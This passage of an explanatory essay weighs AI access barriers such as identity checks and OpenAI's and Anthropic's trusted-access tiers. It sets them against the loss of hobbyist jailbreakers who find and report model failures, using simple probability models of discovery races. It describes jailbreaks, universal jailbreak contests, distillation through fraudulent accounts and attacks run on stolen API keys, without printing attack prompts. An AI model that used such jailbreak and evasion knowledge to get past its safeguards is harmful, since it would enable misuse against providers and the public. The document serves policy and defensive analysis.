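# Access Barriers to AI Models: Deterring Misuse Without Losing the People Who Find Failures

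## What access barriers do and whom they affect

An access barrier is a condition that a company sets on the use of its AI model, such as an identity check, a cap on use, a price or a waiting list. Companies set these conditions partly for commercial and legal reasons, and partly to keep out people who would use the model to do harm. Every barrier also burdens honest users, who must spend money or time, reveal their identity or get permission. This burden is called access friction. Some of these users look for the model's failures and report them, and they often find ones that the company's staff missed.

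Suppose a twenty-year-old wants to connect a program he wrote to one of OpenAI's newer models, and the company asks him to prove his identity. He has only a student card and a digital ID on his phone. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, the company accepts neither, nobody can manually override a failed check, and applicants get no further details about the decision. He keeps his existing access but can't use the new model.

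Suppose first that he wanted software that copies saved passwords out of other people's browsers. The check has stopped him for now. He may borrow a cousin's passport or buy access from a reseller, but the check succeeds in making some people in his position give up.

Suppose the same young man spends his evenings on a chat server where hobbyists try to get AI models to break their rules. Without the access barrier, he would have found a wording within a week that got the new model to write the password-stealing program, and he would have sent it to OpenAI. Instead he goes back to an older model, and OpenAI doesn't learn about the wording until somebody else finds it.

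OpenAI has the same evidence in both cases: an email address, a payment card and a photograph of a student card. Reading the user's prompts might not distinguish the two cases either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or someone planning to break into it. OpenAI also concedes in the announcement that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder.

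### The basic terms

A provider links a user's requests, payments and any ban to an account. Ordinary users type into a website or an app. Developers mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers, usually at a price per unit of text. The provider identifies which account to charge by its API key, a secret string of characters. Thieves want these keys because anyone who holds one can use the account.

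Misuse means using a model to cause harm, for instance to write malware or commit fraud. Providers train their models to decline requests for such help. Many also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past these safeguards.

Jailbreaks differ widely in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of them. It also describes a minor kind that unblocks only requests that are very probably harmless and that the classifier blocks as a precaution. For one competition, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it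 got the model to answer all ten in detail.

Adversarial discovery is finding a model's failures by trying to make it fail. The organised, professional form is usually called red-teaming. A finding helps the provider only after disclosure, when the finder tells the provider or the public. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report failures. The one described in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* specifically targeted universal jailbreaks.

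### Barriers and refusals

An access barrier determines who may use a model, how much and at what price. A refusal comes later, when the model or its classifier declines a request from someone who already has access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes nearly the same distinction between "procedural" controls on the user and "software-level" controls in the AI system. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data (a software-level control) or vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis (a procedural control).

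Refusals and sign-up requirements leave the provider with different information. A refused request produces a record of what the person tried, and often of the rewordings that followed. Anthropic values such records enough that it required 30 days' retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, this policy has real downsides with customers but lets the company study jailbreaks. When people abandon a sign-up form, the provider learns almost nothing except how many did so, and it cannot tell how many jailbreaks they would have reported.

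Refusals also block honest users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign. When it later trained a new classifier against one reported jailbreak, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. Trusted access schemes combine the two kinds of control by giving users who pass an identity check capabilities, or looser refusals, that are not available to the public.

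### The people a barrier sorts

Seven groups matter for the design of a barrier. These are tendencies, with exceptions in nearly every row.

| Group | What it wants | What it can pay | Whether it reports failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | A forbidden answer, a prank, help with a small fraud | Little money or patience; usually one real identity | Rarely |
| Committed criminals | Malware, stolen data, fraud at scale | Their own money, plus stolen cards, keys and identities | Almost never to the AI provider |
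| State-backed teams | Espionage and surveillance | Staff, servers and months of effort | No |
| Commercial copiers | The model's answers, to train a rival model | Large budgets and thousands of false accounts | No |
| Academics | Findings they can publish | Small grants; a real name and an institution | Yes, often in a paper |
| Hobbyist jailbreakers | Amusement, status, an understanding of the model | Plenty of time, little money, sometimes only a pseudonym | Some tell the provider; many tell each other |
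| Professional testers | Fees and reputation | A client or employer pays; the provider knows them | Yes, often in confidence |

The third column gives reason to doubt that a price or an identity check will hinder the worst users most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. It also describes affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into a victim's systems and then switched to the victim's keys for their attacks. The victim's company had passed any checks that applied, and it was billed for the attackers' use.

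Commercial copiers work on a larger scale. They use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. This is legitimate when a company does it with its own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company had attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone.

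Technical skill may be a poor guide to which users are dangerous, so a provider that watches only the experts could miss serious harm from "casual" misusers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each for risk. Technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the other components of the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the findings may not apply to the most careful attackers.

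Casual misusers and hobbyists are also hard to tell apart. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 13.4% of chatbot users said they had jailbroken for entertainment, 14.2% to explore capabilities and limits, and 13.2% to get specific information. Respondents could give more than one reason, so the same person may sometimes be testing the model and sometimes just want an answer. People who want an answer that a chatbot withholds don't necessarily want to hurt anyone.

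Many hobbyists never use a formal reporting channel. *PrompTrend* (2025), a system for tracking jailbreaks across online communities, found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it recorded appeared first on the chat platform Discord. A provider that watches only official repositories sees these techniques after a community has refined them.

A record of reporting failures does not prove good faith either. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed that two of the firms he was extorting had paid him bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. The claim is a criminal's boast, but it is plausible.

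Access barriers rarely affect professional testers, because providers invite them to test models. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. The testers who lose access are therefore mostly hobbyists, and academics who lack the required documents, live in an unsupported country or can't afford access.

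### From staged release to open sign-up and back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it for disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, describes this policy as staged release, in which OpenAI published progressively larger versions and used the time between them to study risks and benefits. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that by August, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had replicated the model, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same.

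OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 about nine months after first announcing it. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help. Both sides have since drawn stronger conclusions than the episode supports. The apparent absence of misuse might mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

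When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and gave approved applicants access through an API. It removed the waiting list in November 2021, which OpenAI (2021) credited to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. The company treated access barriers and refusals as substitutes, relaxing the barriers as it came to trust the refusals.

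In his paper, Shevlane named this arrangement structured access and explained the rationale for it. Once a developer publishes a model's files, it cannot take them back, and recipients can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor and limit use, exclude some users, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane addressed the objection that this concentrates power in developers by suggesting that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He added that publishing the files lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say in how others use it.

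OpenAI opened its image generator much faster. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that the company admitted 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March, added 1,000 users a week in April, and had removed the waiting list by September, with over 1.5 million users. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT to anyone in a supported country who registered. Competitors followed, and for a while a curious teenager could test much the same chatbots as a hired expert.

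Access barriers returned in stages. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some models through its API. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that anyone who thought controlling entry was enough had "a false sense of security". A developer posting on OpenAI's forum, under the title *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, objected that the company was collecting biometric data that a hack or a partner's bankruptcy could expose. In February 2026 OpenAI added its trusted access scheme for cybersecurity work.

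On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A reliable check would have let Anthropic cut off only foreign nationals, which is an argument for identity checks that their critics seldom consider.

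*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the 2026 access barriers as a consolidation of a practice that began with GPT-2. It finds that shared standards are missing. Each laboratory sets its own access tiers, and outsiders cannot easily learn what criteria it uses or what recourse exists for people who are denied access.

### The case for gates and the case against

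Supporters of access barriers argue that if a model can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human, even brief access by hostile users could cause serious harm. No provider claims that its safeguards stop every jailbreak, so keeping those users away from the model can prevent misuse that refusals would miss. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns against its generally available models but had observed none against the Mythos models, which the public cannot access. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. However, Anthropic can count only the attempts it notices, and barriers this strict also exclude nearly every independent tester.

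Critics of access barriers argue that failures exist whether or not honest people look for them, so if hostile users will find the same jailbreak independently (called rediscovery), turning testers away only delays the repair. Open invitations have turned up serious failures. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants in one public contest, in which one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards options with less oversight, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond their maker's control.

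Both sides can be right about the same model, because they are describing different people who face the same barrier. Their disagreement is largely about selectivity, meaning how much more a barrier reduces hostile use than it reduces honest testing. Shevlane discusses an early barrier with very little selectivity. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find substitutes online. The barrier selected only for persistence, which the hobbyist and the password thief may have in equal amounts. Shevlane allowed that people willing to go to that trouble might be more responsible than average, but he judged it a very imprecise way to control how people use a model.

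## Estimating what a barrier prevents and what it hides

To know how selective a barrier is, a provider needs to estimate how much hostile use it stops and how many failures go unreported because it turned away people who would have found them. Good data for either estimate is rare, but simple models still help by showing which numbers matter most.

### Who gives up when access costs more

Suppose a misuser expects to gain b, after his other expenses, and a barrier adds a burden c in money, time and risk. He continues if b > c, so the barrier deters the misusers whose b is below c. Their share depends on how expected gains vary among misusers.

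Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. The figures below are invented.

| People | Expected gain each | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | $10 | $8,000 |
| 150 | $200 | $30,000 |
| 40 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

A barrier that costs each person $50 deters 80% of these people, but they stood to make less than 1% of the total gain. Raising the cost to $1,000 deters 95% of them, who stood to make 3% of the gain. The last ten people continue until the cost reaches $100,000, and nearly every honest user leaves well before then.

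If the harm to victims is even loosely related to the attacker's gain, a provider that counts the accounts it has blocked will overestimate how much harm it has prevented. The two may not be related, though. Someone seeking revenge on a former partner might make no money and do a great deal of damage.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same inequality to the flood of AI-written patent applications and academic papers. Naito considers making people wait in an office, under an identity check, before they can file an unusually burdensome submission. If someone values a submission at 10,000 and an hour of their time at 30, they give up only when the wait exceeds 333 hours. Naito concludes that well-resourced people can still file valuable submissions despite the wait. The wait does remove mass submissions of low value, because each one requires another wait.

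A one-time check has no such effect on volume. A fraudster who pays $50 to pass it and then targets 10,000 people has paid half a cent per target. Costs that recur for each target are harder to recover. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, points out that a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

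A barrier that attackers face only once can also delay those it doesn't deter. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that because developing an attack takes a lot of initial work, mass attackers are slow to exploit new flaws and tend to choose easy ones. They found this pattern in two million attack signatures.

The value of c also differs from person to person. An identity check is a very small burden for someone who already holds a stolen passport and a large one for a hobbyist who works under a pseudonym. The same inequality applies to testers and misusers, and a hobbyist gains mostly amusement and perhaps a small reward. A uniform burden therefore tends to remove hobbyists along with pranksters, and to leave the testers and misusers with the most at stake.

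Providers can measure part of c directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might do it. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long this takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team cannot try. The developer then compares the total with expert estimates of how long misusers would persist.

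For example, suppose that a harmful project takes 60 days with an unprotected AI model and that safeguards add 40 days. The safeguards stop only people who would have persisted between 60 and 100 days. Anyone less patient would have failed anyway. In the full method, the chance of success rises gradually with time spent, so there is no sharp cut-off. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers lone novices with less than $30,000, and they say it suits harms that take weeks of requests better than harms that take only a few requests.

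### How many failures a group of testers finds

Suppose that N testers work independently and that each has probability p of finding a particular flaw. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Adding this up over every flaw i, each with its own p_i, gives the expected number of different flaws found:

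Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) use this formula for automated testing, where N is the number of random inputs. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) likewise gives each human bug hunter a probability of finding each bug. The example below applies the formula to two hypothetical flaws, one that 1 in 10 testers would find and one that 1 in 10,000 would find.

| Testers | Chance that someone finds the common flaw | Chance that someone finds the rare flaw |
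|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

If a barrier turns away half of the 10,000, someone will still find the common flaw, but the chance that anyone finds the rare one drops from 63% to 39%. If the barrier turns away nine in ten, that chance drops to about 10%.

The provider will have trouble noticing this loss. Ten thousand testers would have sent about 1,000 reports of the common flaw and, on average, one report of the rare flaw. With half the testers gone, the provider's staff still learn of the same common failures, and they may welcome having about 500 fewer duplicate reports.

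A barrier is most likely to hide flaws that about one person in the whole pool of testers would find. The testers who still have access will catch much more common flaws, and even the whole pool would probably have missed any given flaw that is much rarer. There may be a great many of these rarer flaws, though, so the total loss depends on how many flaws exist at each level of rarity.

Böhme and Falk measured something close to this for fuzzing, which means feeding a program random inputs until it fails. They used nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time, and simulated extra machines by rescaling the time each discovery took. 512 machines could find in under a minute the same bugs that took one machine five hours and forty minutes. But each additional new bug took an exponentially growing number of machines, so doubling the machines added only a roughly constant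 number of bugs.

If the same held for human testers, each halving of their number would lose roughly the same number of flaws. Suppose each halving loses three (an invented figure). Cutting testers from 10,000 to 1,000 would then lose about ten flaws, and cutting them from 1,000 to 100 would lose about ten more. Supporters of barriers could argue that losing 90% of testers means missing only ten flaws. Critics could reply that attackers have the same trouble finding anything new, so a large effort by honest testers leaves them little to find. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes what it finds. They estimate that an attacker using the same fuzzer on twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month.

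The result depends on a power-law distribution, in which a few bugs are very easy to find and many are very hard. The result doesn't hold if all flaws are equally hard to find, and jailbreaks might be distributed differently from program crashes. People, unlike machines, also react to each other. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, show that inviting more searchers can lower the chance that anyone finds the object they are looking for, presumably because some stop trying when they expect to lose the prize.

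### The race to find a flaw first

A flaw does harm if a hostile user finds it before an honest tester has reported it and the provider has fixed it. Suppose hostile users would find a particular flaw at a constant average rate of h per month, honest testers would report it at a constant average rate of d per month, and the provider fixes it as soon as it is reported. Hostile users then find it first with probability h/(h + d), the formula that *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses for this contest. If h = 1 and d = 3, the probability is 25%.

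A barrier leaves some share x of the hostile searching and some share y of the honest reporting. The probability becomes xh/(xh + yd), which is the same as

h / (h + (y/x)d)

The barrier affects the result only through y/x, so this ratio can serve as a numerical measure of selectivity. Above 1, the barrier makes it less likely that hostile users win. Below 1, it makes this more likely. At exactly 1 it changes nothing, however strict it is. Some invented cases, all with h = 1 and d = 3:

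| Hostile search left | Honest reporting left | Selectivity | Hostile users find the flaw first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no barrier) | 100% | 1 | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 45% |

Much misuse needs no new flaw, however. A criminal can ask for things that the model will do anyway, or reuse a jailbreak that is already circulating. A barrier reduces this kind of harm whatever it does to testers. Call this harm B, let F be the harm done when hostile users find a new flaw first, and assume for simplicity that B shrinks in proportion to x. The barrier then lowers total harm if

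(1 − x)B > F × (the rise in the chance that hostile users find the flaw first)

If selectivity is above 1, this chance falls and the condition always holds. In the table's last row, the barrier halves B but raises the chance by about 20 percentage points, so it is worth having if B is more than about 0.4F. People who believe that most harm comes from ordinary requests can therefore reasonably accept a barrier that drives testers away, while people who worry mainly about new jailbreaks can reasonably reject it.

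The share of accounts blocked should not be used to estimate x. The $50 barrier removed 80% of the misusers, which would look like success to a provider that checked only sign-ups, but the few with the most to gain probably do most of the searching. If 95% of the hostile searching and only 60% of the honest reporting survive, selectivity is about 0.63, and the chance that hostile users win rises from 25% to 35%.

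Hostile users keep searching while the provider works on a fix, so slowing them down helps even when selectivity is exactly 1. But a flaw they have already found stays open until the provider learns of it. If the provider relies on outside testers and receives three reports a month, the average wait is ten days. Losing 80% of the testers raises it to 50 days. A provider that detects misuse in its own traffic depends less on outside testers.

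Attackers also adjust their effort to the defences. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker sees how fast the defender finds and repairs flaws, and then decides how hard to search. He doesn't search at all if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of the exploit × attacker's productivity / attacker's cost of searching

A barrier raises the attacker's cost, but it also turns away honest testers, so they find flaws at a lower rate. It therefore improves deterrence only if it raises the attacker's cost by a larger factor than it reduces the discovery rate. Doubling the cost while halving the discovery rate leaves deterrence unchanged, though the provider could still gain by repairing flaws faster.

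### Anderson's symmetry result

This balance has a precedent in the debate over whether a program is safer when its source code is public. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. After t hours of testing and repair, a large program's failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find, an attacker needs λ times as long to find any given bug, but the testers have also worked λ times more slowly and left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is still K/t. A barrier that slows everyone equally should likewise have no net effect.

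In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson spelled out the assumptions: there are many bugs, they are independent, people find them at random, and the vendor fixes them immediately. He wanted readers to look for ways real systems depart from these assumptions. IBM, for instance, reportedly fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them.

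Of his exceptions, the one for rare bugs matters most for access barriers. A system might have a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, a thousandth of the total, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found. If jailbreaks are like this, having more honest testers won't put them ahead of attackers, and losing some of them does little harm.

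In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude more generally that as both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) restates the reason: an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to find every one.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. At 50%, the attacker is almost certain to find one. At 99.9%, the attacker's chance is below 10%, because the defender has found nearly every flaw. A barrier that makes both sides equally less likely to find flaws would therefore protect a barely tested system but weaken a thoroughly tested one.

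Anderson also gives reasons not to treat testers as interchangeable. Vendor-paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. Software that seems reliable after one person has tested it at length may show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. A provider that loses 500 hobbyists may therefore not be able to replace them by buying the same number of testing hours from a single firm.

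### Where jailbreaks break the assumptions

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from software security. They were writing about publishing research, but their questions apply here too: whether attackers would find a flaw anyway, whether they share what they find, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it spreads. A provider can easily spread a fix for a model on its own servers, since one change protects every user, but it is less clear that jailbreaks can be fixed completely.

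The discovery formula assumes that testers work independently, but jailbreakers copy each other's prompts and all try the latest trick. If 10,000 testers form 100 groups whose members all try the same things, the formula should use 100, and the chance that someone finds the rare flaw in the earlier table falls from 63% to 1%. By this reasoning, turning away a few people with unusual skills or languages could reduce the chance of finding flaws more than turning away thousands who paste in the same text.

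Sharing discoveries can also make a group more productive. Böhme and Falk found that 32 fuzzers running in parallel, each building only on its own discoveries, did little better than 32 fuzzers that learned nothing. A barrier that breaks up a community of jailbreakers might therefore prevent more discoveries than we would expect from the number of people it excludes. However, this is an analogy from machines to people, and hostile groups benefit from sharing too.

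Clymer and colleagues note that users with no harmful intent may find and share universal jailbreaks, which are then used by novices who couldn't have found them on their own. This sharing reduces the benefit of honest testing. If a fifth of honest finds reach hostile users before the provider fixes them, the 25% chance in the race rises to 40%. Making the barrier more selective can't bring it below 20%, because a fifth of honest finds would still leak even if no hostile users were searching. To get below that, a provider has to either persuade testers to report privately or fix flaws before the news spreads.

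Fixes are also often partial. A provider may block one wording but not its paraphrases, or undo an earlier repair when it trains the model further. If only half of all reports lead to a working fix, the effect on the race is the same as losing half the testers, and the 25% chance again rises to 40%.

How broadly each fix applies matters even more. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula for how many tries testers need to find and close every attack, depending on whether a fix blocks one attack or a whole family of related ones. If there are 1,000 possible attacks in ten equal families, and testers try one at random each time, closing them all takes about 7,500 tries on average with single-attack fixes and about 29 with family-wide fixes. A provider that can only patch individual prompts might need more testers than any open programme could attract. One that repairs whole families could manage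 with far fewer, provided that they don't all try the same things.

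## Checking who the user is

The burden of an identity check depends heavily on which documents the provider accepts and how much the user minds handing them over. Someone with a valid passport and no objection to photographing it may finish in five minutes, while a user with no accepted document can't pass honestly.

### What the user has to do

The lightest check is a code sent to a phone. People can generally open a ChatGPT account without one, but developers need a code by text or WhatsApp before they can create their first API key (OpenAI, *What does phone verification look like?*). One number works for up to three accounts (OpenAI, *How many times can I use the same phone number*).

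A document check requires more from the user, who photographs an original government document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may then have to take a live selfie that matches the portrait on it. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to run this check, which usually takes under five minutes according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Users who fail can retake the photograph, and those who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic to review their case. Like OpenAI, Anthropic rejects student cards and digital IDs.

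Companies have to show that they exist and that the applicant is authorized to act for them. OpenAI asks for the company's legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number. It may compare this information with government records and screen the company for risk.

People who want looser safeguards for security work may also have to prove their profession. Typical evidence is a certificate from a practical hacking exam or a credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws.

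The last requirement is a secure sign-in, because a thief who steals a verified user's password gets that user's access without passing the identity check. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in its trusted access scheme to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on a phone or laptop doesn't count. Users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account for good.

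### What the provider gets in return

The first benefit of identity checks is that they make it harder for one person to open more accounts, because a second passport is harder to get than another free email address.

Identity checks also make bans last longer. When OpenAI began checking documents in April 2025, each document could verify one organisation every 90 days, IT Brew reported, so a banned developer could in principle have returned with the same passport about four times a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a banned user needs somebody else's identity to get another verified account.

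Identity checks also give the provider someone to hold responsible. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the new checks to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must identify their customers, learn each one's normal activity and examine riskier customers more closely. Helton, a security researcher, is unsure whether AI companies are acting out of concern for safety or to protect themselves in court. Either motive would lead them to collect names, but if a criminal has used a stolen identity, the provider will have the name of the person it was stolen from.

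Passports show nationality but driving licences often don't, so a provider that needs to know a user's nationality can't accept every document that proves identity. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in June 2026, when a government order led it to suspend two models.

None of this shows the provider what the user is doing. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that wider access depends on knowing who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A passport can confirm only who the user is. For the other two, providers rely mostly on signed promises and monitoring.

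### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's organisation verification at first applied only to upcoming models and some extra features. heise's *AI access only with verification* reported that the scheme covered 200 countries, which OpenAI didn't name, and that some organisations were not yet eligible. OpenAI justified the scheme by saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. It has since extended verification to other products, including advertising, where it checks the business but not the individual.

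OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, relaxes refusals for people who do security work. In May the company demonstrated the effect with a request for a working exploit of a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refused the request with ordinary access but wrote the exploit for a verified user, though it refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, wrote a program for attacking live targets, but its response described testing it only on a local server.

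In August OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system that screens security requests to general models, and Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
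|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose requests that its general models tend to refuse, so the figures understate how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work. They show that on the most sensitive requests, almost all the difference is between Blue and Red.

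Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have it as an exception. This matters more with each new model because OpenAI relaxes refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, its flagship November releases. On those two models, a researcher who has shown a passport, taken a selfie and bought a security key therefore faces the same safeguards as someone who has done none of this.

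OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, Persona checks the business, and OpenAI decides whether the organisation is suitable and for which tier; buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission. An administrator then turns on access for particular staff or projects. Red also requires a central company login. The most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval and by default accepts API requests only from network addresses listed in advance.

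OpenAI's hardware key rule took effect on 1 September, and individuals who already had access got until 1 October to comply. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) connects the rule to criminals who phish for accounts and resell them. A hardware key makes phishing much harder, but it does less to stop a member from selling his access, since he can hand over the key as well.

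### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began checking users' identities in April 2026. It does this when people use certain capabilities, during routine account reviews, and for other safety or legal reasons. The same month, it started a Cyber Verification Program with one level of access. Since 6 October the programme has had three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

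| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
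| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of testing credentials | Authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every administrator counts towards the seat limits, and on Anthropic's developer platform an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under. Applicants for the two upper tiers must also attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use.

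The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and show certificates, published work or a redacted report. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recent CVE credit. A small firm without such a credential must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference or similar document.

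Anthropic requires users of the programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. However, organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with no retention. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't switch off data retention, but an organisation can ask for that separately.

Individuals can therefore reach only the lowest tier at either company. At Anthropic, a bug bounty hunter who writes exploits for a living can't apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. His only way around this is to register a company, earn a CVE credit in its name and apply as a testing firm, provided he can also meet the requirements on devices, networks and background checks. Doing all that shows some commitment, but it tests administrative skill at least as much as honesty.

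Anthropic doesn't explain why it excludes individuals. A plausible reason is that a user at an organisation has colleagues who may notice misuse, and the organisation has contracts and a reputation to lose. Organisations may also be easier to investigate.

A provider can also spread a capability without checking people more carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a hostile user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore lets some customers have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without letting them prompt it. The company needs to know less about these customers, but they can't look for jailbreaks because they can't prompt the model.

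Both companies' verification schemes are for people who use a model to test software. People who test the model's own safeguards need a different kind of scheme.

### What the checks stop

The market price of a fake account gives a rough idea of how much a check costs people who want to get round it. The best data covers phone codes. Researchers at Cambridge track what underground sellers charge to receive a code on a buyer's behalf, across more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

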